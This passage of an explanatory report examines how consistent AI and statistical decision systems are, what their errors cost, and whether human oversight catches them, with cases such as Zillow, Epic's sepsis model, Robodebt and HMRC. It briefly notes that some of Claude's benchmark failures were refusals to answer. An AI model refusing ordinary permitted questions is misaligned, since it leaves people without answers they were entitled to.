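The gap between the first two columns shows how much a model's answers vary from run to run. The gap is 0.3 points for GPT-6.2 Astra, so it nearly always repeats both its correct answers and its mistakes. For the smaller GPT-6 Luna, the gap is 14 points. If Astra's errors were spread at random, it would get all 16 answers in a group right about 70% of the time, but it actually does so 92.4% of the time.

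These figures probably exaggerate how often the models fail on ordinary simple questions, because the researchers kept only questions that earlier models had sometimes got wrong. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Some of Claude's failures were refusals to answer, and without them Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% in the last column. Claude Sonnet 5.5's score in that column depended heavily on its reasoning setting, rising from 35.3% when it did little reasoning to 67.6% when it did the most. The test does not cover decisions such as pricing or triage.

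### Changes of wording

Customers seldom describe the same problem in the same words, so a model that always gives the same answer to the same message may still treat two customers with the same problem differently. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task. Most agents handled failed tools and changed data formats well, but their sensitivity to paraphrasing varied substantially. Their measure of this sensitivity divides accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the original wording, so it doesn't detect changes when as many answers go from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

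Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, counted changed decisions directly. Four models read 3,822 passages about pairs of people and decided whether each passage favoured one person, the other or neither. The researchers then added the kinds of errors found in everyday messages. At a realistic level of error, the share of decisions that changed was:

| Model | Missing punctuation and capitals | Typing errors | Both, plus informal spelling |
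|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.5% | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.3% | 10.7% | 12.3% |

The three open models always chose the most probable token, so the changes in their decisions came from changes in the text. Some of the changes in GPT-5.4's decisions may have been ordinary run-to-run variation.

Errors in the text were much more likely to change a model's verdict from neutral to one-sided than the reverse, up to 120 times more likely in one comparison. Random errors in the input can therefore produce bias in the output as well as noise. A company that used such a model to screen customers' messages might flag people who type carelessly more often than people who type the same thing carefully.

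### Why the results conflict

GPT-4o produced nearly identical auction prices in repeated experiments but changed its answer on 43% of the divided appeals. The difference must therefore come largely from the tasks and how researchers measured consistency.

Consistency depends partly on how close the decision is. The appeals were chosen to be close, and each had divided the judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a model called Jev, which gives a probability that an answer meets a requirement. A probability above 0.5 counts as a yes. In five runs on one set of answers, about 3% of verdicts changed at least once, and all of those had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. A small shift in a model's assessment can reverse a yes-or-no decision near the cut-off, whereas in an auction it might only move a reserve price from 22 to 23.

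Open-ended tasks also give a model more ways to vary. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, asked eight models to list the main themes in the same customer comments up to ten times. They measured the change between two runs as

1 − 2 × (number of matching themes) / (total number of themes in both lists).

If two lists of five themes have two in common, the score is 0.6. With 100 comments, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.62, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.71 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.88. The scores depend on how similar two themes must be to count as a match. In a second set of runs, Fable's score ranged from 0.36 to 0.81 under different matching rules.

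Fixing the themes in advance made the answers much more consistent. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,000 comments, the score fell from 0.77 to 0.10 when the system used stored themes to which it had already assigned each comment. The number of comments in each matching theme never changed. Splitting the comments into ten batches without fixed themes did not help. But someone still has to create the themes, and a second attempt might produce different ones. Bagal and colleagues did not test whether the stable answers were more accurate.

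Long tasks are less consistent because variation builds up. If a model repeats each of ten steps 97% of the time, and the steps are independent, it repeats the whole sequence only 74% of the time. This helps to explain why legal analysis became more consistent in its simpler version, and why multiple-choice questions were the most consistent of all. The main results line up as follows:

| Task | Models | Consistency |
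|---|---|---|
| Setting auction prices | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Repeated experiments correlated above 0.99 |
| Extracting facts from datasheets | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 | Passed every check in every repeat |
| Applying clear legal rules | GPT-5 | Complete |
| Deciding divided appeals | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% to 50% of questions unstable |
| Complex legal research | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 | Below 26% |
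| Finding themes in comments | Eight models from 2026 | Most themes changed between runs |

On this evidence, a language model that prices policies under detailed rules should be fairly consistent, but one that decides whether a borderline patient is orange or red may not be. An organisation can reduce the variation by running the model several times and taking the majority answer, but this works best when the model is already fairly consistent. If a model gives its usual answer 90% of the time, the majority of five independent runs will match that answer 99% of the time. If it gives its usual answer only 60% of the time, the majority will match it just 68% of the time.

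For borderline cases, it may be better to have the language model extract the facts and a fixed formula make the decision. The decision then changes only if the extracted facts change, and an employee can check them against the original document.

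## What errors, review and model failures cost

Replacing operators with a consistent model pays only if it saves more than it costs. An organisation comparing the two needs to count five kinds of cost:

- Decision errors, such as customers lost to a high quote or claims paid on a low one. Some of these costs fall on customers, patients or benefit claimants rather than on the organisation.
- Operators' time.
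- Building and maintaining the model, including data, testing and retraining.
- Review, which covers checking the model's decisions, responding to its alerts and handling complaints.
- Rare large failures, in which a model makes the same mistake on thousands of cases before anyone stops it.

The first four recur every year, so an organisation can estimate them from its own records. The fifth is harder to estimate, because the organisation may never have had such a failure.

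### Variability near a limit

Squared error penalizes an overshoot and an undershoot of the same size equally. But many operations have a limit they are allowed to exceed only rarely, such as a maximum weight or a budget. Variability then costs money in every case, because operators have to aim well below the limit.

Suppose a loader judges by eye how much gravel to put on a barge with a limit of 100 tonnes, and the company accepts an overload on 2.5% of trips. If the loads follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), 2.5% of them lie more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average. The highest safe target is therefore

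target = limit − 1.96 × standard deviation.

With a standard deviation of 5 tonnes, the target load is 90.2 tonnes. If a consistent loading rule cuts the standard deviation to 2 tonnes, the target can rise to 96.08 tonnes. The extra 5.88 tonnes per trip add up to an extra full load about every 15 trips, with no increase in overloads.

Consistency is worth more when fewer overloads are allowed. If only one trip in 1,000 may exceed the limit, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 3.09, and the same improvement is worth 9.27 tonnes a trip. However, extreme values are often more common than a bell curve predicts, so the company should raise the target gradually and count the overloads.

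### A worked comparison

An imaginary insurer prices 100,000 policies a year. Its underwriters have a mean squared error of 104 and its model has 36, as in the earlier premium example. Each unit of squared error costs $0.05 per decision. An underwriter's time costs $4 per decision, and the model costs $0.20 per decision to run and maintain. Underwriters review a tenth of the model's prices, which adds an average of $0.40 per decision. The yearly costs are:

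| | Underwriters | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Decision errors | $520,000 | $180,000 |
| Underwriters' time on pricing | $400,000 | – |
| Running and maintaining the model | – | $20,000 |
| Review | – | $40,000 |
| Total | $920,000 | $240,000 |

The model saves $680,000 a year before the cost of building it. Half of this comes from smaller errors and half from lower labour costs, so the model would still save $340,000 a year if it were no more accurate than the underwriters. If it cost $1 million to build, it would pay for itself in about a year and a half. An insurer with only 10,000 policies a year would need almost 15 years to recover that, and the model would probably be out of date long before then.

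Suppose a fault raises the model's bias from $6 to $21. The squared error rises from 36 to 441, so the average cost of an error rises from $1.80 to $22.05. The extra cost is about $169,000 a month. If nobody notices the fault, it cancels a year's saving in about four months. The model is cheaper than the underwriters only while its bias stays below about $13.

When the model works normally, a reviewer who corrected every error would save an average of $1.80 per policy, less than half of what the review costs. Reviewing a random tenth of policies is therefore worthwhile mainly because it reveals faults. It costs $40,000 a year and covers that cost if it shortens faults like the one described above by an average of about a week a year.

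The insurer should be able to find the fault within days if reviewers set their own price before seeing the model's. It reviews about 27 policies a day, and averaging over that many reduces the underwriters' noise from 10 dollars to about 2. A 15-dollar change in the average gap between the two prices should then be obvious, provided that the reviewers keep their pricing skills and someone calculates the gap.

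Better data may sometimes help more than extra review. In an Econlib review of the book *Noise*, the economist Arnold Kling criticises it for neglecting the literature on quality control in manufacturing. In that literature, W. Edwards Deming argued that preventing defects early in a process is more effective than adding inspectors at the end. Kling suggests that lenders would likewise gain more from better data on borrowers than from training underwriters.

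### Drift and Zillow Offers

*Drift* is a change in the world or the data that makes a model less accurate than when it was built. It can cause a fault like the insurer's without any change to the software. If repair costs fall, for example, a model fitted to last year's claims will quote too much on every policy.

The American property company Zillow lost hundreds of millions of dollars because its forecasts of home prices were too high. Its Zillow Offers business bought, renovated and resold homes, so it had to predict what each home would sell for months later. Michigan Public (2021) reports that it bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold 3,032. Zillow was therefore buying about three homes for each sale that could show whether a forecast was accurate.

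In November, Zillow (2021) announced that it was closing its home-buying business and cutting about a quarter of its workforce. It reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them in the third quarter than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. The chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices were far less predictable than the company had anticipated.

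The $304 million is about $31,000 for each home bought that quarter, or 8% of the average price of the homes Zillow sold. That 8% error is much smaller than the 55% median difference between underwriters in the best-known noise audit, but Zillow's errors mostly went in the same direction. If 9,680 forecasts had independent errors of about $31,000 each, high and low errors would largely cancel, and the total would typically be off by only about $3 million. In practice they would cancel less, because owners accept offers that are too high and refuse offers that are too low.

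Drift probably explains part of the loss. Fortune (2021) reports that the housing market had slowed, and that sales of homes under $250,000 were flat in May but 23% below the previous year's level in September. Zillow also said it lacked the capacity to renovate and resell homes quickly enough, so it held them for longer.

Investors who sued Zillow alleged another cause. According to *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024), Zillow originally based its offers on an algorithm and the advice of pricing analysts. When it fell behind its competitors, it started "Project Ketchup", which applied systematic "overlays" to these prices to speed up purchases. If the allegation is right, some of the overpayment came from a management decision, and a better forecast would not have prevented it. The case was still open in June 2026, when Zillow petitioned the US Supreme Court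 (*Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger*, 2026).

Drift can also make a model take up more staff time by producing more alerts. The University of Michigan used a model from Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the university paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate. But many of these patients were very ill, and even accurate alerts can disrupt work when staff are short of time.

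### The Epic sepsis model and the wrong target

Some models are flawed from the start because they learn to predict a convenient substitute for what the organisation wants to know. For example, a shop that wants to predict demand may train its model on sales. Once an item sells out, its sales stop even if customers still want it, so the model will underestimate demand for the most popular goods and the shop will order too little of them.

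Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) gives three likely reasons for its poor performance. Epic had tested the model against outcome labels that did not come from clinical criteria, the model did not transfer well between hospitals, and it used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model that uses the order can look accurate in old records while giving the doctor no new information.

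Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested the model's first version in two county emergency departments. It identified only 14.7% of sepsis cases, and only 7.6% of its alerts were correct. In patients who had sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun.

Epic's own tests did not reveal the problem. They used AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found an average of 0.65 in independent studies totaling 922,754 patients.

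Epic changed the target in its second version, released in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the new model learns from each hospital's own data and uses Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on organ failure and suspected infection. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems:

| | First version | Second version |
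|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second row uses cut-offs that catch 60% of sepsis cases. The second version did better at every site, but Epic had also changed the type of model and the training data, so the new target may account for only part of the improvement. The new target still depends partly on doctors' behaviour. In this study, an infection counted as suspected only if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so a case that staff missed would not count as sepsis. The results also leave out the 10% to 30% of sepsis patients who met the definition within an hour of arriving, before they had a blood count.

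Even the better model creates a lot of work. At the University of Michigan, with the cut-off set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, it would have flagged about 800 patients with sepsis in four months, and about 5,300 without it. Spending ten minutes on each false alarm would take nurses nearly 900 hours. But for half of the patients it correctly identified there, the model gave a warning at least seven hours before they met the definition of sepsis.

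Hospitals also have to pay for local testing. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a cut-off score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's cut-off could miss many more cases or raise many more false alarms. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

### Robodebt and correlated error

*Correlated errors*, which occur together across cases or models, can result from a changing market, as happened at Zillow, or from one false assumption in a fixed rule.

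Australia's Robodebt scheme tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the official inquiry. It relied heavily on "income averaging", which spreads a person's annual income evenly over the year. But Australia calculates benefits by the fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost the job and claimed benefits from January to June. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, so the person appears to have failed to report A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming.

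The rule works for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, writes in The Conversation that it is unlikely to be accurate for people without standard full-time jobs. Students are a particular problem because Australia's tax and academic years do not coincide. People without standard full-time jobs are also likely to need benefits for part of a year, so the rule was least reliable for many of those it targeted.

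In the Department of Social Services transcript *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the prime minister and a fellow minister quote the inquiry's findings. The scheme unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 526,000 people, an average of about A$3,300 each. It cost the government A$971.4 million to run and wind back and saved an estimated A$406.2 million, a net loss of A$565.2 million. The inquiry did not try to put a dollar value on the wider harm. It heard evidence from the mothers of two young men caught up in the scheme who had died by suicide.

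The apparent savings from Australia's Robodebt scheme were not real, because the government had to cancel or refund about A$1.7 billion in debts and pay A$112 million in interest. Delay made this worse, as the government continued to raise debts by income averaging alone until November 2019, although critics were attacking the scheme heavily by the end of 2016.

An expert can often find a false assumption in a fixed rule by reading it, and that review costs far less than refunding debts. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that the government make the rules behind automated decisions available to independent experts. It also recommended that agencies record the basis for the savings they expect, and that the government consider having a body audit automated decisions.

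### A check that HMRC dropped

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), had a similar problem in 2025 when it dropped a check it had used in a trial. It was looking for people who had moved abroad but still received Child Benefit. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how the Home Office searched airline records for claimants who seemed to have left the country for at least 12 weeks.

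In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records and removed anyone who still seemed to have a job in Britain. When HMRC expanded the programme in August 2025, those staff were not available. Temporary staff took their place, and HMRC dropped the initial check because it was too complicated for them. By October it had suspended payments to 23,794 people:

| | Pilot | Expanded programme |
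|---|---|---|
| Cases investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Not eligible | 54% | 38% |
| Eligible, or removed by the payroll check | 46% | 59% |
| Still undecided | 0% | 3% |

In the pilot, the payroll check prevented 527 people's payments from being suspended. In the expanded programme, HMRC suspended payments before bringing back a simpler check, and then restored payments to 5,327 people. The two columns are not fully comparable, because HMRC later let people confirm their eligibility by telephone, which probably made it easier to qualify.

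Many of the errors arose because the data recorded planned flights. A family that cancelled a holiday could appear to have left. People who flew out and came back by ferry or train, and residents of Northern Ireland who came home through the Republic of Ireland, could appear never to have returned. The Home Office search also covered five years of travel instead of the 12 months used in the pilot. HMRC didn't notice the change at first because the share of claimants flagged was about the same, which suggests that counting the cases a model flags is not enough to detect a change in its inputs.

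HMRC staff made each decision to suspend payments, but they all relied on the same incomplete travel data, and their involvement did not prevent the errors.

Unlike Robodebt, the programme still appears to have saved money. HMRC estimated gross savings of £60 million, though it had expected £128 million in the first year and has not yet revised its costs. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants, almost one for every suspended payment, so dropping the check saved less staff time than it seemed to. Many claimants had to answer more than 70 questions to get their benefit back. By April 2026, HMRC had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people.

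Working more slowly would have limited the damage. HMRC opened about 200 to 400 cases a week at first, and more than 5,000 in its busiest week. It opened over two-fifths of the cases in the week of 13 October or later, when the problems were already becoming apparent. When it restarted the programme in March 2026, it opened only 50 cases a week, had a separate team check every one, and gave people at least a month to respond before suspending payments.

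### How little a panel of models adds

An organisation might hope to avoid large failures by asking several models and taking the majority answer. But models' errors can correlate, just as operators' can. If the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ, a panel of n models is worth about

effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

independent models. This is the earlier formula for averaging correlated judgements in another form, so the number of effective votes never exceeds 1/ρ.

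In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) asked 32 language models to judge 3,000 items in three sets of language-reasoning tasks. A typical task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. About 100 people had already answered each question, and the researchers counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the most common human answer. On this measure, the 32 models were worth 1.97 to 2.23 independent votes, which implies an average correlation of 0.43 to 0.49 between the models' errors.

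They also compared how each panel's answers were split across the options with how people's answers were split. On this measure, the 32 models were as accurate as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people. They estimated that adding another 32 models would be equivalent to adding at most 0.12 people. People had disagreed on many of the questions, so some of the models' shared "errors" may have been reasonable minority answers.

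In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the votes of nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. If an organisation sent a case to a person only when the models disagreed, nobody would review those 51.

*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges, each a combination of a model and instructions, to check product information for online shops. The panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but it outperformed every individual judge. Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a family of related models and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a different family helped more than adding another from the same family.

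Choosing models carefully can therefore improve a panel more than adding models. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two of them with less accurate models that made different mistakes. This raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Large panels are also expensive. If each model cost the imaginary insurer $0.20 per decision, 32 models would cost $6.40, more than the $4 it pays an underwriter.

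## Whether human oversight catches a model's errors

HMRC staff made every decision to suspend Child Benefit, yet they suspended payments to thousands of people who were entitled to them. *Human oversight* means people check a model's decisions and can change them or stop the model. How many errors this catches depends on what the reviewers look at and whether they have information the model lacks.

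### Three forms of review

An organisation can have someone approve every decision before it takes effect, have someone handle only the exceptions, or audit the results in aggregate.

| | Approving every decision | Handling exceptions | Auditing in aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer looks at | Each answer, before anyone acts on it | Cases that a rule flags or a customer complains about | Averages, totals and random samples |
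| Errors it can detect | Answers that clash with facts the reviewer can see | Mistakes on unusual or doubtful cases | Bias, drift and software faults |
| Errors it tends to miss | Small shifts that affect every case | Confident mistakes on ordinary-looking cases | Rare mistakes on single cases |
| What it requires | Independent facts and enough time per case | Good flags and an easy way to complain | Known outcomes or fresh judgements, and the power to stop the model |

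An audit of average prices would soon reveal the $15 fault in the imaginary insurer's model. An underwriter who approves one of the affected quotes won't notice it, because two underwriters' prices already differ by about $11 on average. If the model misclassifies one fireworks warehouse as a house, the average price will hardly change, but an underwriter who opens the file may notice the error at once.

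Complaints mostly reveal errors in one direction, because people who wrongly lose a benefit will complain, but people who receive one by mistake seldom do. An organisation that relies on complaints could therefore conclude that its model is too strict when it is too generous just as often.

The reviewer also needs independent information, which HMRC's staff lacked and which is expensive to get. If the insurer's underwriters priced every policy again to check the model, they would cost as much as when they set the prices themselves. Glancing at the model's price would cost much less, but it would give them little basis for disagreeing with it.

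### Whether reviewers notice mistakes

In 2019 the computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Some participants saw a risk score along with a short profile of the defendant. They predicted better than people without the score, but worse than the score alone. They also could not tell how accurate the score or their own predictions were. When the score was higher than participants' own estimates, it raised their predictions more for Black defendants than for white ones.

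These participants had no training and no facts about the defendant beyond the profile, so they had little chance of spotting a wrong score. Professionals who know more about a case sometimes do better. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, describe a study of a child welfare hotline where staff sometimes saw incorrect risk scores. The staff had other information about the family to compare with the score, and they followed incorrect scores less often than correct ones, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override a score.

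In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened calls also narrowed a racial gap in an algorithm's recommendations. The algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation, and the staff's decisions reduced it to 9. The staff were therefore not simply approving the algorithm's recommendations, although the smaller gap does not establish that they made fewer mistakes.

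Reviewers can also intervene on the wrong recommendations. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova in which people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. To detect this problem, an organisation has to compare how often reviewers change wrong answers with how often they change right ones, because the number of interventions alone would not reveal it.

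### Recommendations and blame

Reviewers may agree with a model because agreeing is safer for them. The best evidence comes from Kentucky, where judges had risk predictions before the state added recommendations.

From March 2011, court officers there used twelve questions to give each defendant a total risk score from 0 to 24. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2 (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). The officer told the judge by telephone whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24), but not the exact score. In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk and did not change the scoring.

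Albright studied about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. Lenient decisions rose by 50% in low- and moderate-risk cases, relative to the trend in high-risk cases. Judges could already hear the risk level before the change, so the recommendation should have had no effect if it influenced judges only by informing them.

Part of this rise could have come from judges who had ignored risk levels until the law required judges to consider them. Albright estimated that judges had been using the levels in about 80% of cases before the law. With the other 20% accounted for, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases close to the boundary between moderate and high risk. These are relative increases, so a rate of 20% would rise to between 26% and 28%.

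A second test used defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no recorded risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low risk, so being told the risk level should have made little difference. The share of lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points for this group.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame for a mistake. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the error. If a judge keeps someone in jail who would have behaved well, nobody ever finds out. In Albright's model, a judge demands money bail when

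chance of detention × cost of detaining < chance of misconduct × blame for releasing.

Suppose that half of the defendants who face money bail stay in jail, and that the burden on the judge is 10 units for detaining someone and 50 for being blamed for a bad release. The expected burden of demanding bail is then 5, so the judge demands it whenever the chance of misconduct is above 10%. If the recommendation halves the blame to 25, the cut-off rises to 20%, even though the judge's view of the defendant is the same.

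The study's evidence that the recommendation changed decisions is stronger than its evidence that blame was the reason, because nobody measured blame directly. Some judges may have taken the law as a statement of what the legislature wanted.

McKay reports that before the law, judges released 32% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. A 50% rise brings this to about 48%, so judges still rejected roughly half of the recommendations. To do so, they only had to give a brief reason, such as "flight risk". Lee and colleagues note that an earlier version of Albright's work found that judges replaced the recommendation with harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

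An organisation should check who is blamed for each kind of mistake. If a system recommends rejecting an insurance claim, a claims handler who pays it anyway may have to answer for any fraud, while one who follows the system will not. Requiring written reasons only for disagreement gives handlers another reason to follow the system. If the organisation instead required reasons for a random sample of all decisions, handlers would be as likely to have to explain agreeing as disagreeing.

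### Arbitrary scores in college admissions

Retraining a model can change its answers arbitrarily, and Lee and colleagues tested whether these changes affect people's decisions. They worked with a highly selective American university that had stopped requiring standardised tests and wanted another way to help admissions officers decide where to focus.

They built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission. The models used the same method and the same kinds of facts, but one learned from a single year of past decisions and the other from two. On later applicants, their AUROCs were 0.81 and 0.82, so they were about equally accurate. Officers saw the prediction as a score from 1 to 10. The experiment then went as follows:

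1. Both models scored all 19,545 applicants in the 2022 regular admissions round.
2. For each applicant, a random draw decided which model's score the officers would see. The officers did not know which model it came from.
3. The officers read the application as usual, including essays and recommendation letters, and made their decision. No score automatically admitted or rejected anyone.
4. For the applicants whose two scores differed, the researchers compared admission rates when officers saw the higher score and when they saw the lower one.

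The scores differed for 14,305 applicants (73%), and the average difference across all applicants was about one and a half points. Showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The effect did not grow steadily as the gap between the scores widened, and was no larger for applicants who got a 9 or 10 from at least one model.

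Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. But this university admitted very few applicants. Among those with differing scores, it admitted about 4.0% when officers saw the lower score and 4.4% when they saw the higher one. A one-point effect would mean that showing officers the higher score raised an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter, which would matter a good deal to the applicant. The experiment makes a large effect unlikely, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one.

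Lee and colleagues also could not tell whether the officers ignored the scores or used them while sensibly discounting small differences. Applicants with higher scores were admitted more often, but this would have happened even if nobody had looked at the scores, because the models had learned to predict admissions.

The distinction matters because an officer who ignores every score will never pass on an arbitrary difference, but will never catch a model's error either. Neither score in this experiment was known to be wrong, so the experiment could not show whether officers catch errors. The results may not apply where a score comes as a recommendation, as in Kentucky, or where staff have only a few minutes and nothing else to read.

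### Reliance and loss of skill

People may become worse reviewers as they get used to a model. The trial that Wang and Baiocchi propose would measure several effects separately. In this invented example, operators judge the same kind of case in four situations:

| Operator's situation | Cases judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Has never had the model | 70% |
| Uses the model for the first time | 80% |
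| Still has the model after long use | 74% |
| Has just lost the model after long use | 62% |

The *immediate effect* of the model is a gain of 10 points (from 70% to 80%). The *habituation effect*, which comes from getting used to it, is a loss of 6 points (from 80% to 74%). Together they give the overall effect:

overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect = 10 − 6 = 4 points.

The *skilling effect*, the gap between the first and last rows, is a loss of 8 points (from 70% to 62%). An organisation that measured only the overall effect would find the model useful but would not know that its operators had become less able to check or replace it.

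Habituation can also help, and people do not always come to rely on a model more. Lee and colleagues describe a study of sentencing in Virginia, where judges used risk scores less over time.

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four centres in Poland that had started using AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after, when doctors still did some examinations without it. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

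The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 once the AI was in use, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Even with the AI's help, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before it arrived, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. A comparison group of similar doctors who never had the AI would help settle the matter, but the study had none.

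Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may still have been able to recognise adenomas but searched less carefully because they were used to a tool that showed them where to look. They might correct that habit quickly, whereas they would need retraining to recover a lost skill. The study does not show which of these happened, but either would make the doctors less likely to notice a growth that the AI had missed.

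Reviewers may also lose skill through lack of practice. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable expertise include repeated practice with feedback. If a model is wrong in one case in 200 and a reviewer checks 27 cases a day, the reviewer encounters an error only about once every seven working days. New staff who have only reviewed a model's answers may never have learned to judge a case alone.

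### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems that assess people's credit, price life and health insurance, decide on public benefits, or dispatch ambulances and sort emergency patients. The Act does not list systems that order stock or set discounts on clothes as high-risk. It probably does not cover a fixed rule written entirely by people, such as Robodebt's income averaging, because its definition of AI is meant to exclude such rules.

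According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
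- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities can be exempt from this rule. Another provision, Article 26, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

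Article 14 does not apply yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, it takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

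One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, says they had by then published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

Compliance with oversight requirements is also hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may prove little, and experiments on whether people catch errors, which are expensive and depend on the setting. A checklist could confirm that staff had a stop button and had been trained on automation bias. If Albright is right about the cause of the problem in Kentucky, a checklist would miss problems like it, because a judge who follows a recommendation to avoid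 blame may already know its faults.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Unlike the AI Act, Article 22 covers simple formulas as well as AI.

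European regulators have said that an organisation can't avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions merely by having an employee sign each one. The employee must be meaningfully involved and have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

The European Commission has proposed a revision that, according to the digital rights group EDRi (2026), would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into something weaker. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop this revision. The Council announced the states' agreed position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital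 Omnibus*, reports that three-way talks on the final law were the next step.

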